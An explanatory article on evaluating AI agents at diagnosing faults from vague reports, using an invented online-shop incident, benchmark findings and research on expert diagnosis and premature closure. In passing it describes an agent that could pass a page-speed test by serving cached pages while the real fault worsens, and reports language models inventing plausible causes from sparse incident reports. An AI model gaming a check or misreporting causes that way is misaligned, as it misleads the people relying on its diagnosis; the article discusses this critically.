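# Evaluating AI agents on fault diagnosis when nobody has said what the problem is

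## What makes a fault-diagnosis task unspecified?

Fault diagnosis means finding out why a system is misbehaving. It begins with a symptom, something that someone observes to be wrong, such as a patient's fever or a web page that loads too slowly. The investigator then reasons back to the fault, the underlying defect or condition that causes the symptom. Doctors, technicians and engineers do this work, and companies now also give it to AI agents, which are language models that work in steps, using tools to look things up and to act.

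Investigators often start with little information. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who keep online services running, gives "The system is slow" as an example of what a colleague might report. A diagnostic task is unspecified when it leaves out what is wrong, where or when the problem began, or even whether there is a problem. Many tests of agents start after a person has settled some of these points.

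### An invented incident and its vocabulary

Later sections return to this invented incident. An online shop runs as a set of small programs, or services, that send each other requests. The storefront builds the pages that customers see. It calls checkout, checkout calls payments, and payments uses the orders database, which runs on a machine called a storage node. At 14:05, the storage node's disk became slow. It still handles every request correctly, but late, so the database and the services that depend on it wait, and customers see slow pages. The storefront also calls an advertising service, which logs harmless errors every day.

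Here the slow disk is the fault and the slow pages are the symptom. The propagation path is the chain between them, which runs from the storage node through the database, payments and checkout to the storefront. The root cause is the fault at the start of that chain. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces such paths service by service, from the faulty service to the point where somebody notices the trouble.

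Where a chain starts is partly a matter of choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), whose definitions engineers still use, defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which is a bad internal state that may lead to a failure of service. Investigators can judge the cause differently. One stops at the slow disk, another at the worn part inside it, and a third at the missing alarm that should have caught the problem earlier. In practice, the root cause is whichever fault the investigator or test writer treats as the answer. Avižienis and colleagues also point out that many errors never reach the user, and the errors in the advertising service's log are of that harmless kind.

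An agent sees the shop through its telemetry, the records that a running system produces. Telemetry includes metrics (numbers over time, such as the disk's response time each minute), logs (text messages, such as the advertising errors) and traces (the path of a single request, with the time it spent in each service). The harness is the program that feeds these data to the model and carries out the model's actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results on one task.

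Testers usually break a system on purpose, a technique called fault injection, so that they can tell whether a diagnosis is right. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) runs live test applications, including a shop, and injects faults that range from a wrong network port to a corrupted disk sector or hardware that slows down without stopping. It also adds "noises", brief disturbances such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself, which the agent must tell apart from the root cause.

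### Four things a task can leave open

A task may leave open whether anything is wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for network troubleshooting always contained a fault, so "nothing is wrong" could never be the right answer. Telemetry does not easily settle the question, because it can look abnormal when there is no fault. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports that, in a data set called Bank, existing processing methods flagged two components as unusually slow in 97–98% of fault-free periods, though one or other of the two was the root cause in only 7–14% of incidents. Similarly, the shop's advertising service logs errors every day, but a newcomer who finds them during an incident cannot tell that from those lines alone.

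It may be just as unclear what would count as wrong. Google advises that a good problem report gives the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, a way to reproduce it. "The system is slow" leaves out the expected behaviour. A page that takes four seconds to load is a symptom if it took one second yesterday, but normal if the shop has always been that slow during a sale. Written requirements don't always settle the question because, as Avižienis and colleagues note, a service can fail when the specification describes the system's purpose badly. If the shop's specification requires correct answers from the storage node but sets no time limit, the slow disk meets the specification even while customers give up and leave.

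A task may also leave unspecified where and when the trouble began. The shop's symptom appears four steps away from its fault, and such distances are common in real software. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. In 45 of them, the report showed where the software had crashed. The faulty code was at the crash site in 13 of those cases and in a different component in 26. The time of onset matters because it lets the investigator compare the system before and after the trouble began. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), the agent looks after a live system while faults keep occurring, and it never learns from the benchmark which service is responsible.

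The form of the answer can vary too. Jiang and colleagues want the blocks of source code that explain the failure, Lu and colleagues want a service and the path by which its fault spread, and Clark and colleagues want a plain-language diagnosis followed by an actual repair. For the shop, "the storage node", "a slow disk since 14:05" and "move the database to another machine" would all be useful answers, but a grader who expects one may reject the others. In Clark and colleagues' experience, this often happens when a benchmark requires an exact match with a fixed label.

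Repairing code against a failing test leaves almost none of this open. The failing test shows that something is wrong and defines what counts as wrong. It doesn't identify the faulty line, but it fixes the version of the code and the place where the search begins, and the agent can reproduce the symptom at any time. The answer is a patch that makes the test pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports on popular Python projects, requires a patch to make the failing tests pass without breaking any others. Anthropic reports that models' scores on it rose from 40% to more than 80% in a single year.

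That is real progress at repair, but it only partly carries over to diagnosis. As Jiang and colleagues observe, a patch may suppress a symptom without fixing the root cause. If the shop had a test requiring every page to load within two seconds, an agent could pass it by having the storefront show a saved copy of each page, while the disk kept getting worse.

### Simon on ill-structured problems

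Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) gives the classic account of this difference. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions, and ill structured if it fails to meet at least one of them. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between in a "problem space". Third, it can represent the moves from one state to another. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge it might gain along the way. Fifth, if it acts on the outside world, its model of what each action does is accurate. Sixth, all of this takes a practicable amount of computing.

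The shop incident fully meets almost none of these criteria. When the agent considers the disk as a possible cause, no test confirms that it is right. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. Restarting payments may have effects that no one predicted, and there is far more telemetry than anyone could read.

Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague. In chess, choosing a single move is fairly well structured, but playing a whole game is not, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem. Diagnosis is similar. "Is the orders database slower than it was yesterday?" is a well-structured question that one query can answer, but deciding to ask it, rather than something about advertising, is part of the larger, less structured problem. Simon concluded that AI would need no fundamentally new machinery for ill-structured problems,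 only a solver that handles one small, well-structured problem at a time and a memory that keeps bringing in new considerations. He also warned that a solver tends to fit new information to its existing formulation of the problem, and so to keep that formulation too long.

Problem framing means deciding what kind of problem one faces. It determines what counts as evidence and which causes the investigator will consider. In *The Reflective Practitioner*, a study of how professionals think, Schon (1984) says that we "name the things to which we will attend" and set the context for attending to them. He objected that Simon's proposed science of design could deal only with problems that someone had already extracted from a messy situation. That is true of the example he was attacking, a calculation of the cheapest adequate diet from a given list of foods. The objection applies less well to Simon's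 1973 paper, where Simon grants that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them. Both men regard structuring a problem as work, but they disagree about whether a machine could do it by familiar means.

Simon observed that problems become well structured only "in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". In a benchmark, the author does this preparation. Anthropic advises authors to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description. This helps make scores reliable, but an author who follows the advice strictly may frame the problem for the agent. The correct verdict can be definite even when the opening report is vague, because a tester who injects a fault such as a slow disk knows exactly what is wrong, however little the agent is told.

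### One incident, four reports

Report specificity is how much information the opening report gives the investigator about the fault. These four reports, also invented, all describe the same afternoon at the shop.

| Report | What the agent reads | Where the cause may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Node alert | "Storage node: disk response time 200 milliseconds since 14:05, normally 5." | The storage node: a worn disk, a full one, a bad controller, another program using the disk heavily |
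| Checkout report | "Checkout has taken eight seconds per order since 14:05. It normally takes one." | Checkout, payments, the orders database, the storage node, or the connections between them |
| Slow-pages report | "The shop's pages are slow today." | Any of the above, the storefront, the advertising service, a surge of visitors, the visitors' own internet connections |
| Complaint | "Customers are complaining about the site." | Any of the above, or wrong prices, refused cards, a confusing new layout, late parcels, or no fault at all |

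The node alert leaves one component as a possible cause, the checkout report four, and the slow-pages report all six. Each missing detail multiplies the possibilities. If each component could break in ten ways, the node alert would leave ten candidates and the slow-pages report sixty. If the trouble could also have begun in any of the past 24 hours, those sixty would become 1,440 combinations of component, fault and hour. Real systems are larger. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable pairings of a fault with a service in their test applications, counting only single faults.

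An investigator need not check these components one by one, since a single good trace could rule out half of them. The complaint is harder because it adds possible kinds of problem rather than more components, and nobody can say how many kinds there are. The agent has to work out that the customers mean slowness before counting slow components is useful. Wording alone can matter too, since Tseng and colleagues found that rephrasing a ticket changed agents' accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points.

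### Failures that a full specification hides

An agent that starts from the complaint can adopt the wrong frame. It searches the logs for errors, finds the advertising service, and decides that the problem is in advertising. It then has no reason to look at the disk's response times. An agent that starts from the node alert already has the right frame, so a test that used only that alert would give the same score to an agent that frames problems well and one that can't frame them at all.

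An agent can also stop too early. Premature closure means accepting an explanation and ending the search before the evidence warrants it. A related error, anchoring, means staying too close to an early hypothesis when later evidence counts against it. In the shop, "the orders database is slow" is true and fits the symptom, but the fault is one step further back in the causal chain. Lu and colleagues show a real trajectory in which an agent reached the faulty service, didn't read its metrics, went back to check the symptom again, and then blamed a service that was merely affected. An agent working on a failing test can easily tell that it has stopped too early because the test still fails, but a diagnosis usually comes with no such signal.

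In one case from Google's handbook, engineers avoided the trap. A customer's application had become nearly ten times slower, and the slowdown coincided with a rise in one type of database request, which pointed to a missing index. The engineers dropped that theory when they noticed that images, which never touched the database, were slow too. They later found that the root cause was a bug that had let a security scan fill the application's access list with thousands of useless entries, all of which the application checked on every request.

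The remaining failure is to name a fault when there is none or when the evidence is insufficient. Control tasks, which are test cases with no fault, catch the first error. Tseng and colleagues found that agents diagnosed faults in up to 24% of healthy networks. When the evidence is insufficient, an agent should abstain, which means declining to name a cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that when incident reports are sparse, language models sometimes make up plausible causes or restate the symptom as the cause.

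*The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for data-centre networks that abstains by design. About 60% of its abstentions come from gaps in the telemetry and about 39% from conflicting signals. When it abstains, it withholds automatic repairs and passes the incident to the on-call engineers with a summary, because a repair based on a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. In the shop, an agent that blamed payments and restarted it might lose orders in progress, and the disk would still be slow. If the storage node's metrics were missing that afternoon, the best available answer would be that something beneath the orders database is slow and the records do not show what.

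## How do experts work out what the problem is?

Most of the evidence on expert diagnosis comes from people who talk while they work. In a think-aloud study, doctors or technicians say what they are thinking during a case, and researchers sort the statements into steps. Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, recorded seven first-year doctors in a Danish emergency department. They divided each patient encounter into gathering information, generating a hypothesis, identifying cues, testing the hypothesis, confirming it and making the diagnosis. Other researchers control what the expert sees. Smith, Giffin and colleagues (1986), in *Modeling Fault Diagnosis*, gave 26 pilots a scenario and told them only what they asked about, so the tape of each session records the pilot's questions in order.

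In both studies, someone had already noticed a problem. The patients were in an emergency department, and the experimenters told the pilots that something was wrong. We therefore learn more from such studies about how experts find a cause than about how they decide whether there is a problem.

### A few early hypotheses

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka gave the best-known account of how physicians diagnose, called the hypothetico-deductive account, in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes the studies behind it, in which physicians and students thought aloud while they interviewed standardised patients, usually actors who present a set case. The physicians thought of one or a few possible diagnoses early in the conversation, then gathered more information to confirm or refute them.

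An engineer who reads the slow-pages report from the online shop might immediately suspect a new software release, an overloaded database or a surge of visitors. The engineer can test each guess against the telemetry. If the release caused the problem, pages should have slowed down when it went live. If a surge of visitors did, the storefront should be receiving more requests than usual. The engineer checks both, rules out any explanation that doesn't fit the data and looks for new ones if none fits. Early guesses make the search manageable by narrowing thousands of possible questions to a few useful ones, but the engineer has to make them when they know least about the incident.

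Medical students used this method too, so it does not explain what makes someone an expert. The experts had better hypotheses. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) found something similar in software. Twenty developers debugged programs and wrote down their hypotheses, averaging only two per defect. Those who had a correct hypothesis early were much more likely to succeed later. Showing developers where the fault was in the code did not help, but giving them a list of possible hypotheses made them six times more likely to succeed. The sixfold figure is rough because there were so few participants, but it suggests that a hint about what kind of fault it might be helps more than a hint about where it is, although both make a report more specific.

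The early medical studies also found that a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on another, as it should have if diagnosis were a general skill. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* concludes, as most of the field did, that clinical reasoning depends on accurate, well-organised knowledge of the particular domain. If agents resemble people in this respect, a high score on database faults is weak evidence about how an agent will do on network faults.

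### Recognition

Some critics doubted that the physicians were testing hypotheses. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, recounts a 1985 objection by Christine McGuire, a specialist in medical education. She argued that if a diagnosis "pops" into a doctor's head within moments of meeting the patient, the doctor is probably matching a pattern. Elstein himself later became a critic of the theory.

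Doctors who diagnose by pattern matching compare a case with what psychologists call an illness script. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) defines this as a mental representation of who tends to get a disease, how it works, what it looks like and how it usually develops. According to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a few prominent cues are enough to bring a script to mind, and experienced doctors rely on this strategy more than any other. Engineers presumably have scripts too. A script for a failing disk might be that the machine is old, answers arrive late but correct, and the problem gets worse over days.

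Recognition and testing can work together. *The decision-making processes of UK general practice nurse prescribers* presented nurses with staged cases, including a man who had had pain on one side of his chest for a week and had more recently developed spots there. One nurse immediately thought of shingles. But the nurses knew that a first idea could mislead them, and they made a point of reviewing their thinking before settling on an answer. On this view, people recognize a few possible diagnoses and then deliberately test them, which explains why experts and students can follow the same steps with such different results.

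Experts who rely on recognising patterns can misdiagnose a problem. A doctor with no script for a disease may mistake it for the most similar one they know. Réa-Neto and Vieira add that in intensive care, treatments already under way can mask the pattern. Similarly, an engineer who restarts three services before looking at the metrics may hide the signs of the original fault.

### Summing up the case in a sentence

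Doctors often summarize a case in a sentence or two, called the problem representation, after hearing the patient's story and before naming a disease. It should include the time course, the severity, the context, any risk factors, relevant findings that are absent, and anything that doesn't fit.

Réa-Neto and Vieira give an example of two ways a doctor could describe the same patient. The first is as having pneumonia. The second is as an older adult with a weakened immune system who, after a long hospital stay, has sudden breathlessness, a slight fever, a raised level of D-dimer (a substance that blood clots release as they break down) and less oxygen in the blood than the chest images would explain. The longer description makes it easier to think of other diagnoses, such as a clot in the lung, partly because it includes the mismatch between the oxygen level and the images.

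For the shop, a poor summary would be "the site is slow and there are errors in the logs". It mentions the advertising service's everyday errors alongside the symptom, so a reader may assume the two are connected. A better summary would be "since 14:05, every page that needs the orders database has loaded late but correctly, while visitor numbers and log errors have stayed normal". Writing this already requires some diagnosis, because someone has to find out which pages are slow and what the logs usually look like.

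Good summaries are popular in teaching, although evidence that they improve diagnosis is limited. Réa-Neto and Vieira say that summarizing fits what psychologists know about expert reasoning, but that nobody has measured how much it helps in intensive care.

### Tracing the system or matching its symptoms

Unlike doctors, technicians can often take a measurement at almost any point in the system. In 1974 Jens Rasmussen and A. Jensen published a study of how electronics technicians use this freedom. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) summarises what they learned from 40 think-aloud records. In the workshop, technicians usually worked from a mental map of the routes that signals take through a circuit, which they used to decide where to measure and what reading to expect. They took readings in quick succession and judged each one separately.

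In the shop, an engineer tracing the system this way would start at the storefront and test whether checkout responds to it on time. It doesn't, so the engineer tests payments the same way, then the orders database, then the storage node. Each result is either "normal" or "not normal". The engineer needs an accurate map of the system and a normal value for every point on it, but no theory of what is wrong.

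Another strategy is to match the observations as a group to a known kind of failure. Rasmussen describes "state models", which are remembered sets of readings that occur together when, for instance, a plant is running normally or has lost power. An engineer who has seen disks fail might recognize the combination of late but correct answers, the sudden start and the ordinary load, and go straight to the storage node. In later work Rasmussen called tracing "topographic" search and matching "symptomatic" search. Matching is faster, but it works only for failures the engineer has met or read about. Tracing can find a fault nobody has seen before, provided it is on the map.

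The technicians kept to their familiar tracing routine even when thinking carefully about the readings they already had would have offered a shortcut. Rasmussen saw this as a "law of least resistance". The habit may be sensible, since taking another reading in a workshop is easy and a string of simple judgments is less tiring than reasoning about the whole device. When measurements were unpleasant or risky to take, the technicians reasoned from how the device worked. Rasmussen notes that the danger comes when people keep to a routine that no longer suits the situation.

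Rasmussen also found a limit to the think-aloud method. Operators starting up power stations described the state of the plant and what they were doing, but said very little about their reasoning unless something unfamiliar came up. Studies that rely on think-aloud records probably understate how much experts recognise without deliberation.

### Engineers during an outage

*dear researchers* (2026), an open note about incident response, lists several difficulties with online services that don't arise with a broken radio on a workbench. Every minute of an outage costs money. Systems usually get worse or better from one moment to the next rather than stopping altogether, which changes how drastic a remedy people will accept. Nobody understands the whole system, because different teams own its parts.

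The master's thesis *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015) examines one incident at the online marketplace Etsy. On 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, Etsy's personalised home page began showing a generic list of popular items. Allspaw reconstructed the work of eight engineers from interviews, their chat messages, the graphs they had opened and the record of code changes.

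The timeline in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* begins at 1:06 pm, when reports of the fault came in. At 1:18 the engineers noticed that a request that fills the home page's sidebar had become much slower. By 1:24 they were discussing whether a "featured shop" in the sidebar was to blame, and by 1:32 they had narrowed the errors to requests about a single shop, which had closed. At 1:36 they discovered that the link to that shop came from a post on the company's blog rather than the featured shop. The system normally kept copies of answers to avoid fetching them again, but it didn't keep copies of errors, so every visit to the home page sent a new request for the closed shop. The engineers had the sidebar working again by 2:15, with the blog section switched off.

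The team discussed five hypotheses, and after each one somebody looked for evidence for or against it. Allspaw identified three rules of thumb behind their choices. They first looked for a link with any recent change to the software. When they found none, they widened the search to anything they could imagine. Among the possibilities, they pursued the one that came to mind most easily, because the symptoms resembled either a recent incident or an old one that had been hard to solve. These habits are sensible at a company that changes its software constantly. But the team could not have found a closed shop in a blog post with the first rule, because engineers don't keep a record of that kind of change.

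The engineers spent much of their effort limiting the damage rather than finding its cause. They discussed turning off the sidebar almost as soon as they saw that it was slow. A repair like this can also be a test, because if the page recovers without the sidebar, that suggests the sidebar was causing the problem.

The Etsy engineers had to state their hypotheses to share them, but developers working alone may be less explicit. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) observed professionals working on code they knew well. These developers built up a mental model of the program and returned to it repeatedly. Much of what they said was speculation too loose to count as a hypothesis. The study contrasts this with interviews and memoirs, in which many developers describe their debugging as a kind of scientific experiment.

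### Frames and data

The psychologist Gary Klein studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure. In the 2000s he and his colleagues developed the data/frame account of sensemaking, which covers both quick recognition and slow testing. A frame is a story, map or explanation that ties observations together. A few striking observations suggest a frame, which guides what the person looks for and treats as data. When new observations arrive, people can elaborate the frame by filling in details, question it because something doesn't fit, or replace it.

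All of this happened within about twenty minutes in the Etsy incident. The engineers' frame, "something is wrong with the featured shop", led them to look at requests for shop data. They elaborated it when they found the one closed shop. The link from the blog did not fit, so they replaced the frame with one about the blog section. The errors they had already collected were still useful, but now pointed to a different part of the page.

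In the invented shop, an engineer who thinks "the database is overloaded" will count queries. If the count is normal, the engineer could elaborate the frame, perhaps by supposing that the queries have become heavier, question it, starting with whether the counter is working, or replace it with the idea that something beneath the database is slowing it down. In these terms, Simon's warning about keeping a formulation too long is a warning about too much elaboration.

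Starting with a frame isn't itself a mistake. In *How Experts Sensemake*, an online discussion, one contributor describes a consulting project in which a senior partner formed a hypothesis and a team then checked it. The contributor first took this for confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but found that it worked well. This is only an anecdote, but it agrees with the medical studies, in which the best diagnosticians also guessed early. The data/frame account names the available moves but doesn't say how much contrary evidence should make someone stop elaborating a frame and start again.

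### When the true cause is missing from the list

Probability theory offers a rule for weighing evidence, but it has a gap in the same place. Bayes' rule starts with a prior for each possible cause, which is how probable the cause seemed before the evidence came in. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that cause were the true one. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probability, or posterior:

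P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) ÷ the sum of these products over all causes on the list

Suppose the shop's engineer is considering three possible causes: a new release, database overload and a traffic surge. The database suddenly became slow at 14:05 while handling no more queries than usual, which none of the three explains well. The table shows the posteriors, calculated from invented numbers, first for those three causes alone and then with "something else" added at a prior of 0.1, which reduces each of the other priors by a tenth.

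| Possible cause | Likelihood | Prior, three causes | Posterior | Prior, four causes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New release | 0.1 | 0.50 | 42% | 0.45 | 27% |
| Database overload | 0.2 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.27 | 32% |
| Traffic surge | 0.05 | 0.20 | 8% | 0.18 | 5% |
| Something else | 0.6 | none | none | 0.10 | 36% |

With three causes, database overload comes first at 50%. When "something else" is added as a fourth, it comes first at 36%, although the engineer had thought it the least likely beforehand. The three-cause result is calculated correctly but is misleading, because the division forces the posteriors to add up to 100% however badly the listed causes fit. If all three likelihoods were ten times smaller, overload would still come out at 50%. An engineer who looks only at the posteriors will miss the warning that this evidence had only a one in five chance of appearing even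 under the best-fitting cause.

The likelihood of 0.6 for "something else" is the hardest number in the table to justify. An engineer can ask how often a database overload would produce this evidence, but "something else" covers many different faults. Its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable each fault is within the group. Suppose that disk faults make up two-thirds of the group and would produce this evidence nine times in ten, and that nothing else in the group would produce it. The average is then 0.6. If disk faults make up only a tenth of the group, the average drops to 0.09 and the posterior for "something else" falls from 36% to 8%. To set the likelihood properly, the engineer would need to know which faults are missing from the list, and could then add them to it instead.

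So the 36% is a rough estimate rather than a measurement. With these priors, "something else" is the most probable cause whenever its likelihood is above 0.54, and a careful engineer could defend a likelihood above or below that. The calculation still gives a reason to widen the search when every listed cause fits the evidence poorly.

### The fault-tree experiments

People do not seem to make this allowance unprompted. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge incomplete lists of causes, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the numbers. The researchers showed students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The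 students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Some students saw a shortened tree with only three of the named branches. The instructions said that the named categories probably didn't cover everything and that "all other problems" was for the rest. Students who allowed for the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "other". The last column of the table gives the share "other" should then have received, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

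| Group and branches shown | People | Given to "other" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, battery, fuel and engine | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, starting, ignition and mischief | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, battery, fuel and engine | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full fault tree for a car that won't start attributed 39% of failures to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students who saw the tree without those branches gave "other" only about 6 percentage points more than the first group did. They assigned most of the difference to the causes still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

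The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share into "other" on the same shortened tree, while the students moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which slightly understates this difference. The groups of mechanics were very small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found the same pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

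How the list divides up the causes also matters. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program* (1977), a report on the research programme that paid for this work, notes that people gave a branch more weight when the experimenters split it in two. "Something else" combines many causes in one line, so an engineer would probably take those causes more seriously after writing "failing hardware, a network fault or another team's change" instead.

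*How Experts Sensemake* describes the common objection that experiments of this kind set toy problems for unskilled people such as undergraduates. The objection applies only partly to the mechanics, who were professionals judging faults in their own trade. But they were judging from a diagram, whereas a mechanic with the bonnet open can test the starter motor whether or not anyone has listed it. Similarly, Rasmussen's technicians could follow a signal to a fault they had never thought of.

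## Why do experts settle on the wrong explanation?

Investigators who could take another measurement often decide they don't need one. Deciding this too soon is called premature closure. For example, an engineer might find that the shop's database is slow and stop investigating there.

Anchoring is about how people weigh evidence rather than when they stop looking for it. An anchored engineer may keep investigating for hours but explain away every result that doesn't fit their first theory.

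Anaesthetists usually call this error fixation. Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, defines it as sticking to a single diagnosis while the signs that it is wrong pile up, which makes it an extreme form of anchoring. *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes a team that could hardly get air into a patient's lungs after inserting a breathing tube. The team blamed an airway spasm and did not look for other causes. The article also applies the term to a team treating a child whose heart had stopped. The cause was an infusion with ten times the prescribed potassium, which the team never considered.

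Radiologists have another term, satisfaction of search, for finding one abnormality in an image and then missing a second. The first finding can be correct. An engineer makes this mistake when they find a real bug in payments and therefore never look at the disk.

Writers often use "premature closure" and "fixation" interchangeably, but the two look different to an observer. Premature closure leaves a short record, while fixation can leave a long one in which the same idea keeps coming up.

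### What reviews of past errors can show

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors by internists, the doctors who treat general illness in adults. The researchers found the cases through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports, then read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers judged that seven errors were nobody's fault, and they identified 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and organisational problems such as poor communication to 65%. Missing knowledge was an uncommon cause, and the most common was premature closure, which means no longer considering alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis.

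These reviewers knew that each diagnosis had turned out to be wrong. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that people who know the outcome overestimate how probable the right diagnosis looked at the time. Someone who already knows that the shop's disk was slow will see a graph of its response times as an obvious clue that the engineer ignored, even though the engineer had hundreds of graphs to choose from.

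Knowing how a case ended can strongly affect how reviewers judge the doctor's reasoning. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight ambiguous cases each and say which cognitive biases the doctor in the case had shown. The physicians belonged to a society devoted to improving diagnosis, but they could not agree on which biases were present. They also found twice as many biases when the ending implied that the doctor had been wrong.

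In a related experiment, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors marked the trainees' reasoning out of ten. Two versions of each case differed only in the final sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

A collection of errors also includes no correct diagnoses for comparison. Geoffrey Norman, who studies clinical reasoning, points out in a 2014 editorial that nobody knows how many biases a reviewer would find in the records of correctly diagnosed patients, where people would call them heuristics (useful rules of thumb) instead. Doctors who accept their first idea are often right, so to show that stopping early causes errors, a researcher would need to know how often doctors stop just as early and get the answer right. Graber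 and colleagues' cases don't include that information, so the causes they rank are better read as possible causes.

### Handing doctors a wrong diagnosis

Experiments avoid both problems, because the researcher decides in advance who receives the misleading information. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021), each participant examined a mannequin that breathed, had a pulse and answered questions in the voice of a hidden doctor. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. He said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and the doctor had sent him to hospital. Depending on the group, he added that the family doctor suspected a heart attack, suspected a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), or thought it was an emergency without naming a cause. The rest of the script was the same for every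 group.

| Participants | What the family doctor suspected | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Nothing specific | 48 of 52 (92%) |
| Students | Heart attack | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Students | Pulmonary embolism | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Physicians | Nothing specific | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Physicians | Pulmonary embolism | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Among the misled participants, 31 of the 52 students and six of the 23 physicians repeated the embolism diagnosis. It was reasonable to give the family doctor's opinion some weight as evidence. But the patient's answers were the same in every group, and more than nine in ten participants who had heard no diagnosis reached the right one from those answers.

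Misled participants asked about as many questions as the others. The median was seven for both groups of students, and 11 for misled physicians against ten for other physicians. But physicians who had heard "embolism" were more likely to examine the patient's legs, where such clots often form (35% against 5%), and much less likely to give nitroglycerine, a heart drug (21% against 76%). Few participants tested the diagnosis they had been given. The typical student asked one question specific to embolism, and the typical physician asked three. This resembles anchoring more than premature closure, though the trial could not have measured early stopping well because the researchers fixed the time at four minutes, or five for those given the wrong diagnosis.

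A routine test protected most of the physicians. Of the 23 who had heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either named the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that would probably have revealed it. Only 28 of the 52 misled students did either. An engineer who always checks the response time of every layer, regardless of the cause named in the ticket, has similar protection.

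The figures for physicians are less certain than those for students. Meyer and colleagues had planned to recruit about 80 physicians but stopped at 44, when the difference in correct diagnoses passed a threshold they had set beforehand. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to exaggerate the effect. The students' result, a fall from 92% to 27%, is too large to be due to chance.

### Measuring closure through reading time

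Researchers had usually inferred premature closure from wrong answers. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for it in students' reading times. They reasoned that students would read the rest of a case faster if a misleading detail made them settle on a diagnosis, and more slowly if it set up a conflict between two diagnoses.

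Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case had three versions, one with a misleading detail at the beginning, one with it at the end and one without it. Each student saw four cases in each version and no case twice. In one case, a man with pain in his upper abdomen had signs of liver cirrhosis, and the misleading detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens so that the computer could record the time spent on each. Graders gave one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

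| Misleading detail | Average accuracy | Share of answers matching the misleading detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

Early misleading information reduced accuracy by more than half, and students read those cases about 11% faster. They clearly spent less time on the history and the physical examination, but the difference for the laboratory results was small enough to be chance. Late misleading information also reduced accuracy, without a clear change in reading time. Closure may still have occurred in the late condition, since a student who settles on an answer near the end of a case has little left to skip. The experiment doesn't establish that early misleading information does more harm than late, because the difference in accuracy between the two was not statistically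 significant.

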